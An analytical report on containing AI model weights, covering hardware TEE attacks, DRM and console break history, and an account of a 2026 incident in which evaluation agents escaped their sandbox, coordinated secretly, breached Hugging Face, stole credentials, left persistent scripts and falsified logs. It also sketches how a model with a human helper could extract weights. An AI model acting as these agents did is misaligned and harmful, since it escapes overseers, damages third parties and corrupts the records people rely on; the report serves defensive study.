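Intel and AMD don't regard the interposer attacks as failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that company's earlier position unchanged. The companies reason that these products are for data centers, where the operator keeps strangers away from the machines. AMD does accept responsibility for many attacks by hostile host software, as its replies to Staleus and Mior show, but AMD's *TDXRay* also excludes some known side-channel leaks.

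Critics reply that many customers buy confidential computing so they don't have to trust the operator. In some blockchain systems, anyone may connect a machine from any location if its attestation is valid. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that a dishonest technician could install an interposer, a supplier could plant one during delivery, and a government could compel access. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) attributes part of the confusion to exaggerated promises by companies that sell or use TEEs.

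The vendors' position is consistent, but it excludes the attacker who matters most for stolen weights, a thief or helper who owns the machine. NVIDIA also advertises its hardware for protecting weights in other companies' buildings, where people whom the model's developer may not trust have physical access to it. A policy that accepts any genuine chip relies on a protection against all these people that the manufacturers don't claim to offer. If the policy accepts only listed machines in guarded buildings, the vendors' assumption is reasonable, but the guards then provide part of the protection.

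Better hardware could make these attacks harder. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon. The chip pictured is from the Versal line, not a server processor. Protecting the silicon also wouldn't by itself stop an interposer on the memory modules.

### A model alone and a model with a helper

A model acting alone can't install an interposer, so it can't carry out the Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail or DDRop attacks. BadRAM is a partial exception because software can make the necessary change on some memory modules, though AMD has released firmware in response.

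The software attacks matter more, but they all require control of the host. The published flaws give a hostile host power over its guests, and a model running inside a TEE is a guest. To use one of these flaws, the model would first have to break out of its virtual machine or get administrator access some other way. An agent that maintains servers for a cloud company might have that access as part of its job. Staleus and Skyfall require only that access. Fabricked, Mior and the Milan attack also require changes to the startup firmware, which data center staff can often make remotely, but there is little reason to let an agent make them.

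An agent with money could also rent a server outside approved infrastructure and try to make it look approved. Renters don't usually control a server's startup firmware, which would rule out several of the attacks. A key server that releases keys only to listed machines would refuse the rented one anyway, unless the agent could also forge a listed machine's identity.

Human help changes the assessment most for DDRop. A technician with a few minutes at the right rack can install the board without understanding it, and a model that controls the server's software could do the rest. Battering RAM allows a similar division of labor on older servers. The helper needs to reach an approved machine only if the key server keeps a list of them. Otherwise the helper can buy a server, keep it at home and use WireTap or TEE.fail to extract a key that works anywhere. That takes soldering and patience, but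 much less laboratory skill than opening a chip, so more people could do it than the older cost estimates implied.

These limits do little to stop a state or a criminal group with stolen weights, which can buy the processors, hire the specialists and try every published attack. The remaining defenses are a key server that never accepts the attackers' machines and guards around the machines it does accept.

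### Whether AI skill shortens the life of these protections

Many TEE flaws are ordinary programming mistakes in firmware, and AI systems have become good at exploiting such mistakes. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

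Public records already describe many TEE flaws without explaining how to exploit them. Shen and Qin's attack on Milan began with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. In 2026, after extensive study of the firmware, they became the first to show publicly that it was exploitable. If AI makes that kind of work easy, a short notice about an old flaw could soon lead to a working attack, and processors that can't receive a complete fix would be most exposed.

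The evidence on finding new flaws is more mixed. Google's security team spent five months in 2025 reviewing TDX with Intel. According to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, the team used manual work, its own tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. In a post quoted in CRN's *Intel*, Google's researchers wrote that the worst flaw they found would have let an untrusted operator "completely compromise the security guarantees of TDX". The published accounts don't separate the AI's contribution from the people's.

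*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes using agents to look for flaws in the firmware of small commercial devices. The agents found flaws only when people supplied related open-source code and required them to validate each finding. When the researchers just asked for vulnerabilities, the agents gave guesses that were often wrong and hard to check. *Mjolnir* (2026), published a month later, addresses this weakness with agents that reproduce the flaws they find. It targets the firmware and circuit designs of roots of trust, the components on which a chip's other protections depend. These targets are much closer to a TEE than the firmware in the earlier paper.

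These results make it likely that AI will shorten the time a TEE can safely go without an update, though nobody has measured by how much. Defenders can use the same tools, have the source code, and can fix firmware before publishing a flaw. Google's August update reached its servers before customers had to do anything. Attackers have the advantage when the flaw is in unchangeable startup code or the memory encryption, or when the machine's owner doesn't want it updated. A developer that relies on TEEs should therefore expect to retire processors early and to change the weights' encryption key after a serious flaw. AI helps less with physical attacks, since it can advise a helper but can't do the soldering.

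### What laboratory results can measure

Published attacks have succeeded against every major TEE on server processors, which is enough to refute any claim that these protections can't fail. The attacks also put an upper limit on the price of the equipment needed. They don't show how often an attacker would succeed in a guarded data center. In the laboratory, the researchers own the machine, choose its settings and can restart it as often as they like, and nobody is trying to catch them. Even a perfect success rate under those conditions wouldn't show how likely an attacker is to get control of the host in the first place.

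Counting published attacks doesn't give that frequency either. Researchers rarely publish failed attempts, and the list for AMD in 2026 is long partly because one group kept studying a single part of its chips. Reports from the field are sparse. After AMD disclosed three firmware flaws in 2024, Google Cloud said that no evidence of exploitation had been found or reported to it. This is mildly reassuring, but a good attack leaves little evidence. For example, De Meulemeester and colleagues could copy a protected machine's memory and then restore its original state, leaving it running with its attestation unchanged. Estimating the real failure rate would require regularly inspecting servers for added hardware and counting the attempts that guards and administrators had stopped.

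## The field record of copy protection and locked devices

Copy protection has a long public record of attacks by customers, which trusted execution environments (TEEs) lack. Since the 1990s, film studios, broadcasters and game companies have sold encrypted files to millions of people and tried to make them useless outside approved players, which is called digital rights management (DRM). Customers could attack their own devices for as long as they liked, and many published their successes, so the dates of most failures are public. A lock's survival doesn't always show that it was strong, since some locks lasted only because they protected nothing that skilled people wanted.

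### Discs, cables and consoles

The table gives the first major public break of each system. Someone may have managed the same thing earlier in private.

| System | Introduced | Public break | Time | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS, encryption for DVDs | 1996 | October 1999 | 3 years | A software player exposed its key, and all the keys were short |
| HDCP, encryption between player and screen | 2000 | September 2010 | 10 years | The master key leaked, probably through a known design flaw |
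| AACS, encryption for HD DVD and Blu-ray | 2006 | Early 2007 | Under 1 year | Software players exposed keys |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010 | 4 years | A mistake in Sony's digital signatures gave away the signing key |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Early 2026 | 12 years | The startup code couldn't fully withstand physical interference |
| Ultra HD Blu-ray | 2016 | 2017 | About 1 year | Never made public |
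| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | A flaw in startup code that Nintendo couldn't change |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | September 2026 | Nearly 6 years | A flaw in the system software |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 | 16 months | A flaw in the system software |

Weak cryptography explains only the DVD and HDCP failures. The other designs used sound ciphers, and attackers got in through exposed keys or mistakes in the surrounding system.

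Every licensed DVD player contained a key that could help unlock any disc, so one careless software company was enough to defeat CSS, the DVD encryption scheme. Biddle, England and colleagues called CSS a typical "break once, break everywhere" system in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). Security engineers also call this a class break. The code that defeated CSS spread on websites and even T-shirts, although US law had made such tools illegal.

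The designers of AACS, its successor, learned from this and made it possible to withdraw a compromised player's keys. After hackers published a key that worked on every disc then on sale, the system's managers replaced it, and discs with new keys reached shops in May 2007. Hackers had published the replacement by the end of the month. Withdrawing keys also couldn't protect discs already sold, because nobody could re-encrypt them.

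HDCP lasted longest of the three, but researchers had warned in 2001 that anyone who collected the keys of about 40 devices could calculate the master key. Anyone with the master key can make valid keys for devices that don't exist, so blocking individual devices no longer helps. Someone later published the master key, and Intel, which designed HDCP, confirmed in 2010 that it was genuine. The leak changed little in practice, because pirates could already copy films from the discs.

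The PlayStation 3 ran only programs that carried Sony's digital signature. Sony's signing process reused a number that should have been random each time, which let outsiders calculate the secret key and sign their own programs. Sony couldn't fully withdraw that key because the startup code of consoles already sold relied on it. Nintendo had a similar problem with a flaw in the Switch's startup process. It fixed the flaw in consoles made from mid-2018, but the millions already sold stayed vulnerable.

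Ultra HD Blu-ray is the closest precedent for confidential computing. To play these discs on a PC, viewers needed software that ran inside Intel's SGX, an early TEE. Full copies of the discs still circulated from 2017, and a company soon sold a tool for making them. The company never explained where it got its keys. They could have come from an ordinary living-room player, so the copies aren't evidence that SGX had failed by then. "SGX.Fail" later reported defeating SGX's protection of a leading playback program. Intel left SGX out of its new desktop processors from 2021 on, so people who bought PCs with those processors couldn't use them to play discs they had paid for, though pirated copies still played.

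### Pay television

Satellite broadcasters faced a harder problem than disc makers because they send the same encrypted signal to every home, and each customer's receiver must decrypt it. Most put the decryption secrets in a replaceable smart card, a plastic card with a chip. Pirates repeatedly learned to reprogram or imitate the cards of DirecTV, a large American broadcaster.

Unlike film studios, DirecTV could send instructions to the cards with the television signal. In January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, it used this channel to permanently disable pirate cards, reportedly about 100,000 of them. By 2004 it had replaced all its older cards, and as far as is known nobody published a comparable break of their successors. After its original protection failed, the company won by spending money for years on updates and new hardware.

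Pirates can also share the keys a card produces without tampering with the card. Broadcasters change the key that decrypts the picture every few seconds, which makes a single stolen key almost useless. Biddle and colleagues warned in 2002 that a fast enough network could distribute even these short-lived keys. "Card sharing" over the internet later did this, with one paid subscription supplying many homes. Biddle and colleagues also observed that a broadcaster's losses grow with the number of customers who share a key. A developer that encrypts its weights under one key for every site takes the same risk.

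### Consoles that held for years

Weston (2018) quotes an old rule of computer security in *Hardening With Hardware*, a set of Microsoft slides: if a bad guy has unrestricted physical access to your computer, it's no longer yours. He then adds, "We aspire to do more". The Xbox One is the best evidence that a company can keep a device secure even when an attacker has physical access to it.

Microsoft engineer Tony Chen presented the design publicly six years after the console's launch. According to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), written by people from the firmware company 3mdeb who heard the talk, Microsoft treated the owner as the attacker and trusted nothing outside the main chip, not even the memory. Each secret key is available only during the stage of startup that needs it. The chip decrypts a game and then re-encrypts it under a different key before putting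 it in memory. Microsoft aimed to make a modification cost a player more than ten games, or about $600, and didn't try to stop an attacker with a semiconductor laboratory.

The design also limited what an attacker gained from a partial break. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk by Markus Gaasedelen, explains that Microsoft protected each software layer separately and kept changing the keys. Breaking one version therefore didn't let anyone decrypt later updates or games. The only exception was the first startup code, which Microsoft had fixed permanently in the chip.

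Gaasedelen broke that code with a physical attack on the original 2013 model, gaining complete control of the console. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes the attack as unpatchable on early hardware, although most engineering teams could not repeat it. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls it impractical for widespread use. As of late 2026, the break has had little commercial effect on a machine that Microsoft replaced in 2020.

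It is hard to say how much of the twelve years was due to engineering. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), a summary of a second talk, the engineer claimed that the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 were the first consoles to last nearly six years without a break that allowed piracy. That was too generous to the PlayStation 4, since people were running copied games on consoles with older software by 2018. Fewer people were also trying to break the Xbox One, since Microsoft let owners run their own programs in an official developer mode and pirates could get most of its games on PC. *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* (Barr, 2026) similarly credits Microsoft's friendlier treatment of players for hackers not having broken the newer Xbox Series X and S. That is a journalist's opinion, but attackers' motives clearly affect how long a lock lasts, and stolen AI weights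 would attract plenty of attackers.

People had a strong motive to break the newer PlayStation 5's locks, and they did so repeatedly. After narrower breaks on older software, a jailbreak (a break that lets owners run unapproved software) appeared in September 2026. *A New PS5 Jailbreak May Have Just Opened The Floodgates To Piracy* (Parker, 2026) reports that it worked on consoles with software as recent as July's and gave owners access to games without paying. Sony issued an update and required it for online features. Within weeks a modder showed a video of a break that worked on the updated version, and Sony issued another update two days later.

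The Switch 2 jailbreak was more limited. TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026) reports that the researcher Sammy Hajhamid achieved it in about two weeks, using OpenAI's Codex for much of the work. It lets users modify games, but *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time* (Parreno, 2026) notes that it can't run copied ones, and users have to repeat it whenever the console restarts. Nintendo's next major update, on November 10, fixed the vulnerability 19 days after the jailbreak became public, according to *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026).

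### Denuvo and the value of a few weeks

Denuvo, made by an Austrian company of the same name, is a commercial product that protects individual PC games much as a hardware lock would. When a player first starts a game, Denuvo's server issues a license that works only on that player's computer, and checks scattered through the game keep testing the license.

William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated what this protection is worth. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he examined 86 Denuvo games that appeared on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. He treated the date of each crack as random so he could compare games that lost their protection early with games that kept it. Since publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, he estimated them from user reviews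 and player counts.

Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in a game's first week cost about 20% of revenue, and one after six weeks about 5%. After twelve weeks, so few people were still buying that a crack made practically no difference. Slashdot puts the average loss at 19%, while heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks. Crackers may choose popular games first, so the crack dates may not be random, which would weaken the comparison. The decline over time is still plausible, and some publishers act on it. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that companies such as Square Enix often remove Denuvo after half a year to stop paying for it.

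Copy protection on games has lasted anywhere from hours to about three years. In 2026 a new kind of bypass appeared that, according to Outlook Respawn, tricks Denuvo into treating a pirated copy as legitimate. TechSpot reports that it worked on major games such as *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours. Tom's Hardware stresses that a bypass differs from a full crack. A bypass leaves the game's checks in place and requires users to switch off important Windows security features, whereas a full crack removes or disables the checks. The first full crack of a 2026 game took just over a month. *Mortal Kombat 1*, from 2023, lasted about three years, probably because few crackers can do this work and they had other games to crack.

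Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, promised a technical countermeasure. In September 2026, Denuvo also filed a lawsuit in California against an anonymous cracker known as voices38 over 26 games. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, points out that the list of games was already out of date when Denuvo filed it. Tagliaferri (2026), in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, reports that a group known for the bypasses closed after the lawsuit, while other people continued to release cracks.

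### Games that need the publisher's server

Some games depend on the publisher for a server as well as a license. The player's computer draws the world and takes commands, while the server decides what happens in it. This is service dependence, and it makes a copied game disc useless without the server. How well it prevents unauthorized play depends on how much the server does.

Electronic Arts' 2013 city-building game *SimCity* required a permanent internet connection, and its developers said the servers performed a significant part of the calculations. Within two weeks of its release, a player had modified the game to run without them. The company released an official offline version a year later. The servers were useful for trading between cities and saving games, but a single city could run without them.

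In *World of Warcraft*, the server controls the monsters, the rewards and every character's belongings. Volunteers rebuilt the server software by studying how the official game behaved. They took years and got many details wrong, but players accepted the result. One unofficial server, Nostalrius, had about 150,000 active players when its operators closed it in April 2016 after a legal threat from Blizzard, the game's publisher. The publisher of *City of Heroes* shut the game down in 2012. A small group kept a server running in secret, reportedly from leaked original code, until its existence became public in 2019. The publisher licensed one of the successor servers in 2024.

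These cases suggest that service dependence is weak containment for an AI agent if the developer's server only checks a login while the weights sit on the customer's machine. Someone will remove the check, as happened with *SimCity*. If the server performs the inference, an outsider has to rebuild the model or steal it. A few patient volunteers could rebuild one of these games, and some inaccuracy did no harm. Rebuilding a frontier model takes far more money, although an openly released model may already be good enough for the outsider's purpose.

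### The argument from the darknet

Biddle and colleagues all worked at Microsoft, which was then developing its own trusted computing technology, so their pessimism about DRM attracted attention. By "darknet" they meant any network through which people share copies, from file-sharing programs to friends passing discs around. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some users of any widely distributed file will have it in a form they can copy.
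2. People will copy files if it is possible and interesting to do so.
3. Fast connections link those people.

Copy protection only has to fail once for unprotected copies to spread. An expert who unlocks a film can share it as an ordinary file, which others can play without any skill. Making the lock ten times harder to open reduces the number of experts who can open it, but has little effect on supply as long as one of them shares the result. Filming a cinema screen also produces an unprotected copy, without breaking any lock. The AI counterpart is training a new model on another model's outputs.

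The argument has held up well for films and games, but protection can still be useful. Biddle and colleagues named one of the main exceptions themselves. If people share only within small, isolated groups, even a weak system works well, because each group needs its own expert to break it. They thought the interesting cases lay between such isolation and unrestricted sharing, where slow connections or the lack of a search engine delay the spread of a copy. In Volckmann's results, a delay of twelve weeks can be worth a fifth of a game's revenue.

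Legal action can also slow distribution. Courts forced Napster, the first big music-sharing service, to block copyrighted songs from its central index, and its users left. But decentralized networks replaced it, and the Denuvo lawsuit seems to have had a similar result, with one group closing while others carry on. Trusted hardware might even help pirates. Stuart Schechter, Rachel Greenstadt and Michael Smith argued in 2003 that a file-sharing network could use remote attestation to keep out the altered software that investigators would use to disrupt it.

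Another reply is to compete with free copies on price and convenience, which Biddle and colleagues advised because stronger locks make the legal product less attractive. Streaming services later succeeded largely on convenience, even though pirated copies of their shows appear quickly. This approach doesn't help with containment, because selling better legal access to a dangerous model would not make a stolen copy safe.

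The first premise fails most clearly for AI. Biddle and colleagues limited it to files distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users and explicitly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets. Weights that never leave a developer's own data centers are an industrial secret, so the darknet argument gives no reason to expect them to leak. The argument applies more to weights installed at many customers' sites, because their distribution is closer to that of a DVD.

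The paper also describes binding a program to one machine as easier than protecting a film, because the program only has to resist tampering, while a film also requires the player to hide a secret. Even so, attackers had broken every deployed system of this kind as of 2002. Binding a program works if nobody can imitate the approved machine's identity and nobody can remove the check. Attackers have recently defeated Denuvo in both ways, with bypasses that deceive its checks and cracks that remove them. Weights fall into the harder category because, like a film, they are passive data, and any suitable inference program can run them once someone has read them.

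### How far the comparison with model weights holds

The number of devices in hostile hands is the greatest difference, and it strongly favors the AI developer. Suppose that each of n holders has an independent chance p of extracting a protected file. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of a million customers has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak, a leak is almost certain, at 99.995%. With 50 customer sites and the same chance per site, the overall chance is 0.05%. Sony sold about 87 million PlayStation 3 consoles, while a frontier model might run in a few dozen buildings. But the advantage of having few sites disappears quickly when the holders are more capable. If each of the 50 sites has a 1% chance of losing the weights, perhaps because a state has targeted them, the overall chance is about 39%.

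Film players and consoles also ship with the keys that unlock their content. A developer that serves its model over the internet gives customers no such key, which is the best position for a defender. Attested key release is weaker if the developer accepts any genuine processor, because attackers can then practice on hardware they own, as console hackers do. Releasing keys only to specific approved machines removes that opportunity.

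File size offers less protection than it seems to. In 2002, when most homes had 56-kilobit modems, Biddle and colleagues thought only very determined people would download films. A compressed film of 700 megabytes took about 28 hours to download. At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary home speed today, a terabyte of model weights takes about 22 hours. Size mostly helps to prevent the initial theft, because a developer can limit a data center's outgoing traffic and notice a transfer that large.

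The cost of running a stolen model is a more lasting obstacle. The darknet needs what Biddle and colleagues call "ubiquitous rendering devices", and practically every phone can play a stolen film. A terabyte of model weights would need at least six of Nvidia's B200 GPUs just to fit in memory, in a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars. This would keep most people from running a stolen frontier model at home, though companies rent out such servers by the hour. The cost also matters less for containment than for piracy. The harm from piracy grows with the number of people who use the copy, but one rogue agent, or one criminal group with a single server, may be enough to cause the harm the developer feared.

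AI developers are better placed than console makers to update their defenses. Sony can withhold online features from a PlayStation that lacks the latest software, but the owner can decline the update and keep the jailbreak. A developer controls its own servers and can update all of them or switch off those it can't repair. To do the same at a customer's site, it needs the customer's cooperation or a permission to run that expires. Hardware is slow to replace in both places. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which discusses proposals for guarantees built into AI chips, predicts that older chips with few or no such guarantees will keep running for years. Updates also can't reach a file that a thief has already decrypted. DirecTV could disable pirate cards because they still had to receive its signal, but a stolen model in readable form can run without any contact with the developer.

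Crackers also tend to announce their work, which lets the company start fixing the flaw. Nintendo could close the Switch 2 flaw within weeks because Hajhamid had published it. A state or criminal group that extracted a model's weights would try to hide the theft from the developer. The developer therefore can't count on the cycle of breaks and repairs that kept pay television in business.

An AI developer also faces stronger attackers than console makers did. Microsoft could regard the Xbox One as secure if an attack cost more than $600, because a thief gained only some games for one console. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, 130,000 times as much, and a thief needs to succeed only once. Most of the people who attacked consoles were hobbyists or small commercial pirates, so their failures are weak evidence of what an intelligence service could do. They did have large communities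 that shared discoveries, an advantage that secret attackers partly give up, but AI may now make up for that loss. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod First Wins* (Barr, 2026) describes amateurs using AI tools to break into consoles that were supposed to be locked. In containment, the model itself may be the skilled attacker.

This mixed record makes it hard to accept the claim in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that hardware security measures, which it proposes building into AI chips, have "generally proven quite secure". The Xbox One supports that claim, but the Switch, which is more than three years newer, was broken within 13 months. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) is more cautious and lists restricting weights to approved, licensed chips as an open research question.

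The least favorable difference may be how long protection must last. A game publisher has made most of its money after twelve weeks and can then remove the lock. A model's commercial value also falls as better ones appear, but its capacity for harm doesn't fall with it. If a model can break into computer systems, a copy that starts running two years after the theft may still be able to do so, unless defenders have improved in the meantime. Containment has to last until openly available models can do the same things, when the lock has little left to protect. Depending on the capability, that could take less than the Xbox One's twelve years, but it will often take much longer than the period for which Denuvo's customers pay.

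## Incidents in which agents acted outside while their model stayed inside

A lock on stolen weights may have to hold for years. With service dependence, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so stopping inference there should stop the agent, even if it has broken into machines on several continents. OpenAI had to stop inference in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How refusing a request stops an agent

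In security, a foothold is a machine on which an intruder can run code. The model generates the commands an agent sends to its footholds, so if the developer refuses the agent loop's next request, every foothold stops receiving new commands, however many there are. Commands already under way will still finish.

A developer can refuse to serve a loop by revoking a credential or by switching off the model. Revoking a credential stops the loops that use it without affecting other customers, but the developer has to know which credential to revoke. Switching off the model stops every loop that depends on it, including those the developer doesn't know about, but it also cuts off every customer. If the loop runs on the developer's own machines, staff can also end the program.

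OpenAI had that advantage in July 2026. It was running the agents in its own evaluation environment, and the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype with no customers.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

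METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research prototype powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, powered the rest.

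The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then entered Hugging Face's systems, looking for solutions to the test or clues about how its grader worked. OpenAI states in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together) in under 13 hours.

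| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders trace an alert to the test and let it continue |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the package service, revokes their credentials, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
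| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own network leads the company to begin stopping the test |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and announces their involvement |
| July 23 | By this date, OpenAI has reports that the affected model family is offline, and it has locked down the weights |
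| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the research prototype and models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI identifies and shuts down one more version from the same family |

### The delay before anyone cuts off inference

OpenAI could have ended the runs at any point during the incident. The agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on July 8. The alert that led to the shutdown came at 12:03 on July 19, eleven and a half days later and more than eight days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face.

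OpenAI had seen parts of the problem earlier but hadn't recognized how serious it was. On June 27, its responders correctly linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, they found that agents had administrator-level control of the package service. They repaired the service, but the leaders handling the incident didn't realize that agents were using it to coordinate. Testing resumed two days later, and within a day the agents were back on the internet.

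On July 19, responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store and gained full control of one of its servers.

Hugging Face had already shut the agents out by the time their inference was cut off, so the cutoff did not end the attack. Something close to an accidental test of service dependence had happened earlier, around the start of July 12, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of all the central coordinators METR identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, which METR attributes partly to the attack's failure to produce useful clues. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. The remaining agents continued the attack and downloaded Hugging Face's source code early on July 13, so ending many of the runs was not enough to stop it.

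Stopping all of them requires a complete list of what is running. OpenAI's list had to include models derived from the prototype, but it left out a version that had little traffic until July 29. OpenAI doesn't suggest that agents hid this version.

The victim of an attack may not be able to ask for a cutoff either. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it didn't know whether the attacker was using a commercial model or an openly released one. It therefore couldn't know which developer to call, or whether any developer could stop the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies connected OpenAI's agents to the attack on July 20, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and Hugging Face recognized two of them as stolen.

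OpenAI has since expanded its use of automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this works as planned, a pause would come about an hour after detection, well under the 13 hours the agents needed to spread through Hugging Face. OpenAI is also working toward fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

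According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had refined the monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this result may overstate how well the monitoring would detect a different kind of attack.

### Programs and keys that outlast the agent

Ending inference stops an agent from making decisions, but it doesn't stop programs the agent has already started. On Hugging Face's machines, the agents installed a script that checked for new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. If OpenAI had stopped the agents then, the script would have kept checking but received no new commands. Other programs needed no further commands. METR describes "trip-wires" that agents set up to send information about the test's grader to the message board after their own runs had ended.

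A script that an agent leaves behind can keep copying data or deleting files, but it can't adapt to a new obstacle. Defenders can remove it like other malicious software. Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories they had used for messages.

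Material that an agent leaves behind is more dangerous if another agent finds it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19 a different internal model found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Switching off only the research prototype would not have prevented this, because the second model had its own source of inference.

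A copy of the agent loop can remain after the agent stops, and it becomes an agent again once the original service or a replacement model answers its requests.

### Whether the weights left OpenAI

The published reports, including OpenAI's technical report and the accompanying summary, don't establish whether any weights left OpenAI during the incident. OpenAI says it afterward moved the affected versions of the weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. In a July 28 update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) also wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. These precautions make sense whether or not a theft occurred, so they aren't evidence either way.

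METR's investigation doesn't settle the matter because its agreed scope excluded the extent of the security compromise. It also covered events only up to July 13, six days before agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Some commentators demanded that OpenAI prove no copy of the model was running elsewhere. They wanted developers to provide such proof after every escape, even when theft seemed unlikely, just as companies in other safety-critical industries must show that their systems are safe. Other public requests were more general. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to publish a technical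 report once its review was complete.

In response to the demand for proof, others said that nobody had reported any sign of stolen weights and that the usual design of these systems made theft unlikely. Developers generally limit how much data can leave the inference server, and an agent that takes over the separate machine running its code still has no access to the weights. To reach them, it would have to break into more systems, which should set off more alarms.

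The separation between machines is the stronger part of this reply. It fits OpenAI's account, in which the cluster the agents took over supported the virtual machines where they ran code. The point about alarms is less reassuring, since OpenAI had already misjudged several alarms, and the secrets that agents read on July 19 included credentials for its security monitoring tool. Agents also copied at least one OpenAI secret, a signing key for the package service, to an outside site, though a key is far easier to smuggle out than a model's weights.

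Logs of the agents' actions may not be enough to prove that the weights stayed inside. METR found that agents had falsified the record of some actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR found altered results in transcripts OpenAI had supplied, so the two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. Records the agents couldn't reach, such as independent measurements of the data leaving the servers that store the weights, would be more convincing proof.

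### Stolen or purchased access

Service dependence doesn't stop an agent that obtains inference as a customer. OpenAI could switch off its research prototype without affecting paying customers. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, OpenAI stopped the evaluation but kept the commercial service running, and METR used the same model to analyze the incident. An agent loop outside OpenAI could in principle have continued by calling that service with a stolen credential or a paid account.

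OpenAI's report doesn't describe any agent doing this. It does show that the agents were good at finding other people's credentials. They found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. According to OpenAI, they also accessed four accounts on four other services during the incident.

An agent using the commercial version would face more safeguards than the agents in the test did. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and harness could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But an agent with its own loop wouldn't have to use that harness. The safeguards on OpenAI's servers, which check requests before they reach the model, are more dependable.

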